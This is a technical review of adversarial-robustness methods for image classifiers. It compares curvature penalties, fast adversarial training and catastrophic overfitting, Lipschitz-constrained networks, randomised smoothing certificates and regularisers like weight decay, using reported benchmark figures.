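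Real networks rarely have a gradient of exactly zero, but a gradient penalty pushes the gradient towards zero at the training images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspected that their penalised Swin-B had overfitted in this way.

### Curvature regularisation

*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) first measured what adversarial training does to curvature. They took ordinarily trained ResNet-18 networks, trained them a little longer on adversarial examples, and estimated the eigenvalues of H at 100 test images. Each eigenvalue is the curvature along one direction. The extra training sharply reduced the largest eigenvalues, so the loss was closer to linear in the more robust networks. This fits poorly with Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear.

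They then derived a bound to show why low curvature should help. Let c be the rise in loss needed to cause a mistake, g the gradient at the image, and ν the largest eigenvalue of H. If the quadratic approximation holds, any perturbation that fools the network has an ℓ2 length of at least

$$\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right)$$

With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, this minimum is close to 1 when ν is close to 0. It falls to 0.5 at ν = 4 and 0.25 at ν = 24. The bound is exact if the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature. On CIFAR-10, the cosine of the angle between these two directions averaged 0.43 before the adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

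Their method, CURE, penalises curvature without computing H, which for a CIFAR-10 image has over nine million entries. Exact second derivatives would also be misleading in a ReLU network, because its logits are made of flat pieces and all the bending happens where the pieces meet. CURE instead compares the gradients at two separate points:

$$L_r = \|\nabla_x L(x+hz) - \nabla_x L(x)\|^2$$

Here z is the direction of the FGSM step, rescaled to length one, and h is the distance between the two points. If the loss is linear between them, the gradients are equal and the penalty is zero. In the numerical example above, the slope is 0 at the image and 0.04 one step away, so comparing the two would reveal the curvature that a gradient penalty misses.

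CURE counts as non-adversarial because, although it moves the image in a harmful direction, it does not search for the worst point or train the network to classify the image it reaches. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied it to ordinarily trained networks for 20 passes through the data. The next table compares their results with those of adversarial training from the same period, at a budget of 8/255.

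| Network and training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% | 33.70% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 79.4% | 43.7% | – |
| WideResNet, CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% | 38.50% |
| WideResNet, adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.3% | 45.8% | 44.04% |

The paper's abstract describes this as "on par with adversarial training", which is generous. The larger CURE network trails adversarial training by 4.4 points under PGD and 5.5 under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy is also lower. But its robustness is mostly real. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to only about three points below the PGD result. The gradient-free attack SPSA left 44.5% accuracy, so SPSA was weaker than PGD, as expected when robustness is real.

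Some of the gap between CURE and adversarial training came from the training recipe. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) retrained both methods on one architecture with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. Under their strongest attack, accuracy was 45.43% for CURE and 48.79% for adversarial training, up from 37.57% and 44.54% for the published models. They credit the improvement largely to a better learning-rate schedule, so these figures don't isolate the effect of softplus.

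Low curvature seems to explain much of the robustness of adversarially trained networks, but probably not all of it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that it does explain this robustness, because a penalty aimed only at curvature produced so much robustness. Yet their CURE network was less robust than full adversarial training, even though its curvature profile was almost the same as that of an adversarially fine-tuned network. They suggest that effects beyond the second order, or poorly chosen settings, account for the difference.

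### Local linearity regularisation and its inner search

CURE checks the loss at one nearby point in a fixed direction. Qin and colleagues search the whole permitted region for the point where the linear approximation is worst, and penalise the error there:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)\big|$$

If δ* is the perturbation that the search returns, local linearity regularisation (LLR) trains the network on

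$$L(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x)+\mu\,\big|\delta^{*}\cdot\nabla_x L(x)\big|$$

up to a constant weight on the first term. The γ term keeps the loss close to a straight line and the last term keeps that line from being steep. Together they cap the damage, because no perturbation within the budget can change the loss by more than γ plus the change that the gradient predicts for it. Removing the last term lowered accuracy under attack from 51.13% to 49.38% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.00% to 41.30% on ImageNet.

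The search for δ* works like PGD but maximises the approximation error instead of the loss, so each step takes about as much computation as an attack step in adversarial training. Qin and colleagues used 10 or 15 steps for their main CIFAR-10 networks.

They also tried shorter searches, dropping the last term of the penalty, and the results show how much LLR depends on the searches. All the networks below use the same architecture and a budget of 8/255.

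| Training on CIFAR-10 | Search steps | Clean | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1 | 88.45% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training | 2 | 76.63% | 0.00% |
| LLR | 1 | 93.03% | 1.60% |
| LLR | 2 | 90.46% | 44.50% |

LLR gives almost no protection with one step, but a second step adds 43 points. The linearity penalty itself also helps, since two steps were not enough for adversarial training, which needed four to reach 45.91% in a separate test on a slightly wider network. LLR therefore makes a short search more effective but still needs one.

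Its best CIFAR-10 network had a reported robust accuracy of 52.81%. AutoAttack later measured 52.84%, making this the only one of 49 models whose published figure it did not lower. Adversarial training on the same architecture had 49.79% robust accuracy under Qin and colleagues' strongest attack. A year later, an adversarially trained model by Rice and colleagues, on a different network, surpassed the 52.84% result with 53.42% under AutoAttack.

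On ImageNet at 4/255, a network trained with two-step LLR kept 47.0% accuracy, and one trained with 30-step adversarial training kept 39.7%. LLR took 7 hours to train instead of 36. But 30 steps is a slow baseline, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later trained a robust Swin-B at 4/255 with three steps, so a fivefold speedup is too much to expect over a modern recipe. At 16/255, LLR needed ten steps, did no better than adversarial training (6.1% against 6.3%), and lost 13 points of clean accuracy.

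### Catastrophic overfitting

If the loss were exactly linear within the budget, FGSM would find the worst perturbation in one step. Single-step adversarial training relies on the loss staying close enough to linear for this to work, which it often does for a while.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on FGSM examples of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. Until about the 23rd epoch, FGSM was a good substitute for PGD, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM. Then accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, the network learns to resist FGSM but loses its robustness to stronger attacks.

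This can happen when the loss curves within the budget. Suppose that along the FGSM direction the loss is 0.5 at the original image, 2.0 at half the budget and 0.1 at the full budget. FGSM jumps to the full budget and returns an image that the network classifies easily. Training on that image does not lower the peak at half the budget. PGD takes smaller steps and would stop near the peak.

In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Lin (2025) tracked "abnormal adversarial examples", on which the attack step lowers the loss instead of raising it. In a run with perturbations of up to 16/255, a few appeared before the collapse. Their number rose 19-fold in the training pass when the collapse began, and reached about 66 times the earlier level in the next pass. Robust accuracy fell from its peak to almost zero within 18 weight updates. Leaving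 these examples out of training delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, so they probably both result from the distorted loss and make it worse.

A popular remedy starts the FGSM step from a random point within the budget. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, this raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 the network again ended with 0% accuracy under PGD. An earlier explanation was that the random start helps by giving the network more varied examples. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with PGD but set every pixel's perturbation to +ε or −ε, which removes the variety. Accuracy was 50.64%, close to the 50.48% from ordinary ten-step PGD training.

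They argue that the random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter on average, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. At a budget of 8/255 with the recommended settings, the average length is about the same as if every pixel value moved by 7/255. Plain FGSM training without a random start kept 45.35% accuracy with a step of 7/255, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start, but only 36.35% with the full step of 8/255. They stopped all three runs early, before any collapse could affect the results.

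### GradAlign and noise

Shorter steps postpone the problem at the price of training against weaker attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own method, GradAlign, keeps the full step and penalises the bending of the loss directly. It draws a random point x + η within the budget and adds to the training loss

$$\lambda\,\big(1-\cos(\nabla_x L(x),\,\nabla_x L(x+\eta))\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. Unlike CURE, this penalty ignores the length of the gradients. A loss that rises steeply in a straight line receives no penalty, so GradAlign alone is unlikely to make a network robust. GradAlign keeps the direction of the FGSM step reliable, and training on the resulting examples provides the robustness.

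Lin compared GradAlign with other single-step methods on CIFAR-10, in experiments first published in 2023. The next table gives accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts, averaged over three training runs. Lin trained and attacked each network at the same budget and did not stop any run early.

| Single-step training | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 46.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
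| GradAlign | 47.77% | 34.87% | 27.90% | 11.53% |
| N-FGSM | 47.91% | 36.23% | 27.14% | 8.30% |
| Random start with Lin's penalty | 46.14% | 32.17% | 23.87% | 10.62% |

At 12/255, adding GradAlign raises robust accuracy from zero to 34.87%. Few stacked defences have such a clear effect. AutoAttack would probably lower all the non-zero figures somewhat, but a difference of this size does not depend on the choice of attack. However, the gain is over a baseline that had collapsed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ten-step PGD training kept 50.48% at 8/255 and 30.65% at 16/255 on a similar network under the same kind of attack, so GradAlign brings single-step training close to multi-step training but does not appear to make it better.

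N-FGSM does about as well without any penalty. In Lin's version, it adds random noise of up to twice the budget to the image and takes a full FGSM step from there. Training on noise alone fails, but N-FGSM also searches for a harmful direction at every update, so the two results are consistent. The noise seems only to stop the network from bending its loss around the attack. It is not settled why N-FGSM works. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's argument about shorter perturbations cannot explain it, because the noisy image can end up further from the original than the budget allows.

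Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, arrived at a similar method by simplifying GradAlign. They first aligned the logits at the two points instead of the gradients, which halved the training time and improved the results. They then dropped the alignment and report that the noise alone prevented the collapse. Lin also tried combining GradAlign with N-FGSM's noise. He found no workable settings at GradAlign's original step size, and with a smaller step the results were similar to GradAlign alone. Alignment and noise apparently fix the same problem, so using both adds little.

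The noise is only a partial solution. At 32/255 its results varied by nearly eight points between runs, and on CIFAR-100 at that budget it scored 0.00%. The random start was unreliable on CIFAR-100 even at 8/255, where it averaged 10.58% with a spread of 13 points, which suggests that only some runs had collapsed.

Other repairs use the curvature measures described above. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalises the same approximation error as LLR and also rescales the attack step. Lin's own method penalises the number of abnormal examples and how far the attack moves the network's outputs for them, and it needs no extra backward passes. Adding it to N-FGSM raised accuracy by 0.40 points at 8/255 and 1.06 points at 16/255, but the gain at 16/255 was smaller than the spread between N-FGSM's runs.

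### What the repairs cost

Speed is the usual argument for replacing adversarial training with a penalty. By the count in the previous section, a gradient penalty takes five passes per batch, which is fewer than the eight for PGD-3 training but more than the four for plain single-step training.

The single-step model is also more robust in the closest available thing to a fair comparison. In the 2020 AutoAttack tests, a CIFAR-10 network trained with a random-start FGSM step had 83.34% clean accuracy and 43.21% robust accuracy at 8/255. The larger CURE network had nearly the same clean accuracy, 83.11%, but 38.50% robust accuracy. Because the architectures differ, the exact size of this 4.71-point gap means little. CURE's short fine-tuning saves time if an ordinarily trained network is already available, but each update needs gradients at two points and then differentiates through them.

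GradAlign gives up most of the computation that single-step training saves. It needs the four passes of FGSM training, two more for the gradient at the random point, and at least another two to differentiate the alignment with respect to the weights. The total is at least eight, no fewer than PGD-3 needs. Lin also names this double backward pass as GradAlign's main drawback. N-FGSM stays at four passes, since drawing random noise takes almost no computation, and it matches GradAlign on CIFAR-10 at budgets up to 16/255. On this evidence, N-FGSM is the better choice for small images and ordinary budgets.

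The remaining argument for a penalty is that it is more reliable. Single-step training collapsed on Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' Swin-B at only 4/255, a budget at which it usually doesn't collapse on CIFAR-10, while training with the gradient penalty ran to completion on the same network. A practitioner with a large model may reasonably accept a fifth pass to avoid the risk of losing a long training run. Noise might remove that risk without extra computation, but the CIFAR results are a poor guide to whether it would do so for a large transformer.

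Work in 2026 has not yet changed this balance. In August, Johnson and Rim still cited the penalty on gradient misalignment as the way to prevent catastrophic overfitting. Their own penalty takes the equivalent of 2.8 PGD steps, so it is slower than single-step training.

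## Bounding sensitivity: Lipschitz constraints and randomised smoothing

Gradient and curvature penalties control the loss only at or near the training images, so a network's outputs can still change sharply elsewhere. A Lipschitz constraint limits how fast the outputs can change anywhere. A defender who knows that limit can prove, with a short calculation, that no perturbation below a certain size can change a given answer. Adversarial training offers no such proof. Randomised smoothing gives a similar guarantee by adding noise to the input at prediction time. At the usual perturbation budgets, however, provable accuracy is far below the accuracy that adversarially trained networks keep under attack.

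### From sensitivity to a guaranteed radius

A function f is L-Lipschitz if every pair of inputs satisfies

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

The smallest such L is the function's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change. For a classifier, f(x) is the list of logits.

To change the answer, an attacker has to close the correct class's lead over some rival. If the logits move by a total distance s, the attacker does best when one logit falls by s/√2 and the other rises by s/√2, which reduces the lead by √2·s. A perturbation δ moves the logits by at most L‖δ‖₂, so the answer cannot change while

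$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{z_y-\max_{r\ne y} z_r}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

This guaranteed radius is called a certificate, and computing it takes one forward pass. With L = 1 and a lead of 0.5, the radius is 0.35.

A large lead is weak evidence of robustness unless L is known. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a lead of 10.2, but a perturbation of length 0.07 erased it. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24, which corresponds to a lead of only about 0.34.

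A small Lipschitz constant L also means little unless the top logit has a lead over the others. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) point out in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* that the most stable model gives every image the same scores. Shrinking all the logits doesn't help, because the lead shrinks along with L.

### Why multiplying layer bounds is loose

A linear layer's Lipschitz constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU has a constant of 1. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper bound for the whole network. Ten layers of norm 1.5 give a bound of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, though the network's true constant may be much smaller.

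The product is exact only if the direction that each layer stretches most is also the one that the next layer stretches most. Suppose each layer acts on two values, with odd layers multiplying the first by 1.5 and the second by 0.5, and even layers doing the reverse. Each pair of layers multiplies both values by 0.75, so ten layers shrink every perturbation to about 0.24 of its length. The product bound is still about 58, so a certified radius based on it would be 243 times too small.

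Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for large networks. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, obtain tighter upper bounds by solving a smaller optimisation problem for each layer and considering only inputs near a chosen point. As that region shrinks, their bound approaches the size of the Jacobian at its centre, the quantity that Jacobian penalties reduce. But a tighter bound does not move the decision boundary. If an adversarial example lies 0.07 from an input, as for the ResNet-56 above, no valid certificate for that input can exceed 0.07 unless the network itself is changed.

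### Spectral normalisation, Parseval networks and orthogonal layers

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, so that no layer stretches its input by more than a factor of 1. Takeru Miyato and colleagues introduced it in 2018 for networks that generate images. It also makes a layer shrink signals in every direction that it stretches less than the maximum. If a matrix stretches three directions by 2, 1 and 0.5, normalisation changes these factors to 1, 0.5 and 0.25. A signal that shrinks by half in each of ten layers ends up about a thousand times smaller, and the lead may shrink with it.

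An orthogonal matrix avoids this because it preserves the length of every vector, as a rotation does. For a stack of orthogonal linear layers, the product bound is exactly 1 and exactly right. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, pushed weights towards orthogonality by following each training update with a correction:

$$W \leftarrow (1+\beta)\,W-\beta\,WW^{\top}W$$

The correction moves each stretching factor s to s + β(s − s³), which raises factors below 1 and lowers factors a little above 1. Residual networks add a block's input to its output, and the sum of two 1-Lipschitz functions can have a Lipschitz constant of 2. Parseval networks take a weighted average of the input and output instead. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, controls the last layer.

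The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) puts the resulting bound for the whole network at no more than 1, but this holds only if the correction fully succeeds. On CIFAR-10, Cisse and colleagues used β = 0.0003, which lowers a factor of 1.2 by only 0.00016 per update. They found the factors tightly clustered around 1, but even a factor of 1.05 in each of ten layers gives a bound of 1.63. Parseval training therefore reduces sensitivity but does not guarantee a limit on it.

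Later methods enforce the constraint. One stores an unconstrained matrix θ and uses exp(θ − θᵀ), which is orthogonal for every θ, as the weights. In two dimensions, this matrix is always a rotation, and training only chooses the angle. Another method keeps the weights orthogonal by taking each training step along the curved surface of orthogonal matrices. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use this second method to train networks with up to two billion parameters. They also prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves length only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign, so they replace convolutions with operations that shift some channels by one pixel.

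Standard attention layers, the core of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### What the constraint costs in expressive power

In principle, a classifier with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can represent any decision boundary. With two classes, the score can be the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This function is 1-Lipschitz and is zero exactly on the boundary. Its certified radius at each point is the full distance to the boundary, which is the largest radius possible.

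Such functions are hard to build from constrained layers. The absolute value |x| is the sum of ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). If each weight matrix must have a norm of 1, the first layer can output x/√2 and −x/√2, and the last layer can add the results with weights of 1/√2. The network then computes |x|/2, which has half the slope that the constraint allows. Sorting the two hidden values instead of applying ReLU recovers the full |x|, so many certified networks use sorting or absolute values as activation functions. Brau and colleagues cite proofs that suitable constrained networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, but they know of no such proof for several outputs.

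In practice, Lipschitz-constrained models lose a lot of clean accuracy. The best LipNeXt model reaches 57.0% on ImageNet, compared with 77.20% for the adversarially trained Swin-B. Much of this loss probably comes from training the model to score the correct class far above the others. When Hu and colleagues trained for a radius of 1 instead of 36/255, clean accuracy fell to 41.0%.

### Randomised smoothing

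Randomised smoothing can turn any classifier into one with a certificate. It makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Training with noise gave Goodfellow and colleagues almost no protection on MNIST. In randomised smoothing, the guarantee comes from the vote, and training with noise only teaches the underlying classifier to recognise noisy images.

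Suppose the classifier gives the leading class on a fraction p_A of noisy copies and the runner-up on a fraction p_B. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of copies. The old and new clouds overlap heavily if δ is small compared with σ, so the fractions can't change much. Let Φ be the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. In the worst case, Φ⁻¹(p_A) falls by ‖δ‖₂/σ and Φ⁻¹(p_B) rises by the same amount. They meet at a radius of

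$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

For σ = 0.5, p_A = 99% and p_B = 1%, the radius is 1.16. Smoothing is also a Lipschitz constraint, because the noise limits the rate at which Φ⁻¹(p) can change to 1/σ, whatever the weights of the underlying network.

More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognise. The defender must estimate the fractions by sampling, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, usually set at 0.1%. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the defender can conclude only that p_A is at least 99.93% at that error rate, which caps the radius at about 3.2σ. Hu and colleagues object that even a 0.1% error rate is too high for security-critical uses, and that thousands of forward passes per image make smoothing impractical.

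### Converting the standard budget

Most certificates of this kind limit the ℓ2 norm, while the standard CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255 in ℓ∞. An attacker who moves all 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 makes a perturbation of length

$$\tfrac{8}{255}\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.74$$

An ℓ2 certificate of 1.74 therefore covers the whole standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The conversion is safe but stricter than necessary, because the certificate also covers changes that the budget forbids, such as moving three pixel values across their entire range. A network could resist every perturbation within the budget and still have an ℓ2 radius much smaller than 1.74.

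The strongest recent certificates without sampling are well below 1.74. Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with BRONet, an orthogonal network that Lai and colleagues published in 2025. The training data for both networks in the table included synthetic images from a diffusion model.

| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ budget covered | BRONet (2025) | LipNeXt (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | – | 87.2% | 92.7% |
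| Certified at ℓ2 36/255 (0.14) | 0.65/255 | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| Certified at ℓ2 72/255 (0.28) | 1.3/255 | 67.4% | 68.6% |
| Certified at ℓ2 108/255 (0.42) | 1.95/255 | 54.5% | 55.8% |

LipNeXt has more than seven times as many parameters, but its advantage at the largest radius is only 1.3 points. Data seems to matter more than model size, since adding the synthetic images raised a mid-sized LipNeXt from 43.3% to 54.9% at that radius. The returns from more data also diminish, since Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

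On ImageNet, LipNeXt certifies 41.2% of images at a radius of 36/255, and a version trained for larger perturbations certifies 22.4% at a radius of 1. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to about 6.1.

### Adding adversarial training

Neither BRONet nor LipNeXt trains on adversarial examples. The known Lipschitz constant limits how far an attacker could reduce the lead, so their losses can penalise any lead too small to withstand that reduction. This resembles the exact formula for a linear classifier, but for a deep network the limit overestimates how far an attacker can reduce the lead. Adversarial training can underestimate this because its search may miss the worst perturbation.

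Randomised smoothing benefits from training on adversarial examples. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) took two to ten attack steps against the average prediction over one to eight noisy copies of each training image. They then added the same noise to the resulting adversarial image and trained on the noisy result. The next table compares their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, without extra training data, with that of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, who trained with noise alone.

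| ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ budget covered | Noise only | Noise and adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.15/255 | 61% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 43% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 22% | 38% |
| 1.75 | 8.05/255 | 10% | 24% |

Each figure comes from the best model at that radius, so no single network achieves all the figures in a column. Salman and colleagues also had more models to choose from, but selection is unlikely to explain gains of 12 to 16 points. Training against attacks on the smoothed classifier, which makes the predictions, gave noticeably higher certified accuracy than ordinary adversarial training of the underlying classifier followed by smoothing.

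These 2019 results still compare well with the 2026 certificates that need no sampling. At a radius of 0.435, which covers 2/255 in ℓ∞, one of Salman and colleagues' models certified 68.2% of images and had 86.2% clean accuracy. LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at a slightly smaller radius. On a sample of 500 ImageNet images, the best smoothed model certified 28% at a radius of 2, more than LipNeXt certifies at a radius of 1. According to Hu and colleagues, later work improved smoothing further by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. LipNeXt's advantages are speed and a guarantee that does not depend on sampling.

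The evidence for combining Parseval networks with adversarial training is much weaker. Cisse and colleagues replaced half of each training batch with one-step adversarial examples and tested only with FGSM. They measured perturbations as a signal-to-noise ratio, and the two sizes below are about 1% and 2.2% of the image's L2 norm.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 1% | CIFAR-10, 2.2% | CIFAR-100, 1% | CIFAR-100, 2.2% |
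|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.62% | 67.21% | 44.62% | 34.49% |
| Parseval | 81.76% | 69.10% | 55.41% | 41.19% |
| Adversarial | 86.75% | 84.87% | 56.71% | 51.78% |
| Parseval and adversarial | 86.89% | 84.53% | 58.86% | 39.56% |

Cisse and colleagues describe the combination as more robust than either method alone. But on CIFAR-10 it performed almost the same as adversarial training alone, and on CIFAR-100 it was more accurate at the smaller perturbation size but 12 points less accurate at the larger one. A version without the weighted averages scored 52.60% on CIFAR-100 at the larger size, so the averaging may have caused the drop. The test is too weak to establish more, since even the ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 67.21% accuracy at the larger size. Cisse and colleagues reported no certificates.

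### Why prefer a lower number that is proved

For any one network and budget, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. No attack can break the lower bound if the proof and the software are correct. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the highest certified accuracy among Salman and colleagues' smoothed models, which used extra training data, is 25%, while the best model on RobustBench has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. In ℓ2, LipNeXt has 55.8% certified accuracy at 0.42, and the best RobustBench model has 87.28% accuracy under attack at 0.5. These gaps reflect both real differences in robustness and loose proofs, so they do not show how much more robust the adversarially trained networks are.

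Published robust accuracies have repeatedly fallen by tens of points under better attacks. Certified accuracy is lower, but it does not depend on the tester's skill. It can also settle comparisons that attacks cannot. Salman and colleagues' models had higher certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 than Cohen and colleagues' models achieved under attack. Apart from sampling error, no future attack can reverse that ranking, because it could only lower the figures for Cohen and colleagues' models.

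Not every Lipschitz method provides this certainty. Khan and colleagues penalise a network when random noise around a training image changes its internal representation too much. Their best MNIST model kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.2, while the accuracy of the unconstrained models collapsed. Sampling cannot establish a limit that holds everywhere, and they acknowledge that their result is measured, not certified. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model kept 88.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, a harder test, at the larger budget of 0.3.

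Certificates cover only the stated norm, and they guarantee that an answer is stable but not that it is correct. Problems in the software can also make a certificate invalid. Spectral norms usually come from an iterative estimate that approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates the norm and makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe an audit that exploited flaws in the code of GloRo, an earlier certified method. The software certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. They raise a related concern about LipNeXt, which trains with low-precision arithmetic to save time.

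Adversarial training is still probably the better choice for users who want the most protection at 8/255. Its measured accuracy is well above 25%, and audits have usually lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained models by only a few points. A certificate is worth its drawbacks when the relevant perturbations are small and a false claim of safety would be worse than a modest one.

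## Regularisers against overfitting: weight decay, data augmentation and weight averaging

Researchers developed weight decay, data augmentation and weight averaging to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits accidental details of its training images and does worse on new ones. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update. Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of the images, such as cropped or blended ones. Weight averaging uses a running average of the weights from many training steps to make predictions. All three add very little computation.

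These regularisers give an ordinarily trained network almost no robustness at the usual perturbation budgets. Most image classifiers already use weight decay and random crops, probably including many of the undefended networks that fall to about 0% accuracy under attack. Such a network generally fails under attack on its training images as well as on new ones, so there is no gap in robustness for a regulariser to close. Adversarial training does produce a gap, because the network becomes more robust on its training images than on new ones, and the same methods then help considerably.

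### Fragile features that predict the label

It seems natural to expect that a network that generalises better will also be harder to fool. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give a reason why it need not be. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

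$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Suppose two features both have an average agreement of 0.5 with the correct class. An attacker can lower the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.8, so under attack they average 0.4 and −0.3. The second feature is useful but not robust, because an attacker can make it favour the wrong class. Ordinary training uses both features because it considers only their agreement on clean inputs, which is the same. A regulariser can improve clean accuracy without removing the second feature.

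Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain such features. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked a class at random and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network classify the image as that class. They then relabelled the image to match, so an image that a person would still see as a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained from scratch on these images reached 63.3% accuracy on normal, correctly labelled test images, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data and 10% for guessing. Since the new labels matched the images only through the perturbations, the perturbations must have contained patterns that also help to classify normal images.

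Gabriel Goh measured how much the perturbations had also shifted the visible, robust features towards the new label, and found that this leakage could account for only a small amount of accuracy. In another version of the experiment, a fixed rule determined the new label from the old one, so every dog was labelled a cat, for example. A network that learned the visible shape of dogs from this data would call a normal dog in the test set a cat. The actual network still reached 43.7% test accuracy, so it had learned fragile features even though robust ones also predicted its training labels.

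In the reverse experiment, the team started from an unrelated image for each training image and altered it until it produced the same response as the training image in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. This should preserve the features that the robust network uses and make the others useless for classification. Ordinary training on the altered images produced a network with good clean accuracy and some real robustness on the original test set. When the team used an ordinary network to alter the images, the network trained on them had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness. Ordinary training can therefore produce a fairly robust network if the data lack fragile features, but removing them this way requires an adversarially trained network.

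An example based on their analysis of Gaussian data shows what adversarial training changes. Suppose the classes differ in two directions. In the first, the class means are +1 and −1 and the variance is 1. In the second, the means are only +0.1 and −0.1, but the variance is 0.001. The most accurate linear classifier divides each mean by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 100. It classifies 99.95% of clean inputs correctly, but only about 62% when an attacker can move each input by a distance of 0.1. Adversarial training has roughly the effect of adding the same variance to every direction, and adding 0.1 changes the weights to 0.91 and 0.99. Accuracy under the same attack rises to about 83%, while clean accuracy falls to about 87%. A method that optimises only clean accuracy would keep the weight of 100, because the second direction is the better predictor.

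Fragile features may not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite perturbations by Preetum Nakkiran that fool a network, although a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile features are generally useful, and proposes judging a feature by whether it helps under several different ways of training. But ordinary classifiers will still learn a feature that helps only them, which is enough to explain why regularising them does not make them robust.

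### The case for weight decay

Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin take the opposite view, that adversarial examples are mainly a symptom of overfitting. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) shows that tilting a linear boundary along a direction in which the images hardly vary can bring it arbitrarily close to the images with almost no change in accuracy. In *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018), they argue that ordinary training tilts the boundary this way to fit a few noisy images, and that weight decay prevents it.

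Their argument starts with a linear classifier, whose score is ‖w‖ times the image's distance d from the boundary. The logistic loss is then log(1 + e^(−‖w‖yd)), so the length of the weight vector determines which images influence training. Take two images at a distance of 1, one on the wrong side of the boundary and one on the right side. If ‖w‖ is 10, the misclassified image influences the boundary about 22,000 times as strongly as the other. If ‖w‖ is 0.1, its influence is only about 1.1 times as strong. Strong weight decay keeps ‖w‖ small, so training moves the boundary away from all the images instead of adjusting it mainly for the few that are misclassified.

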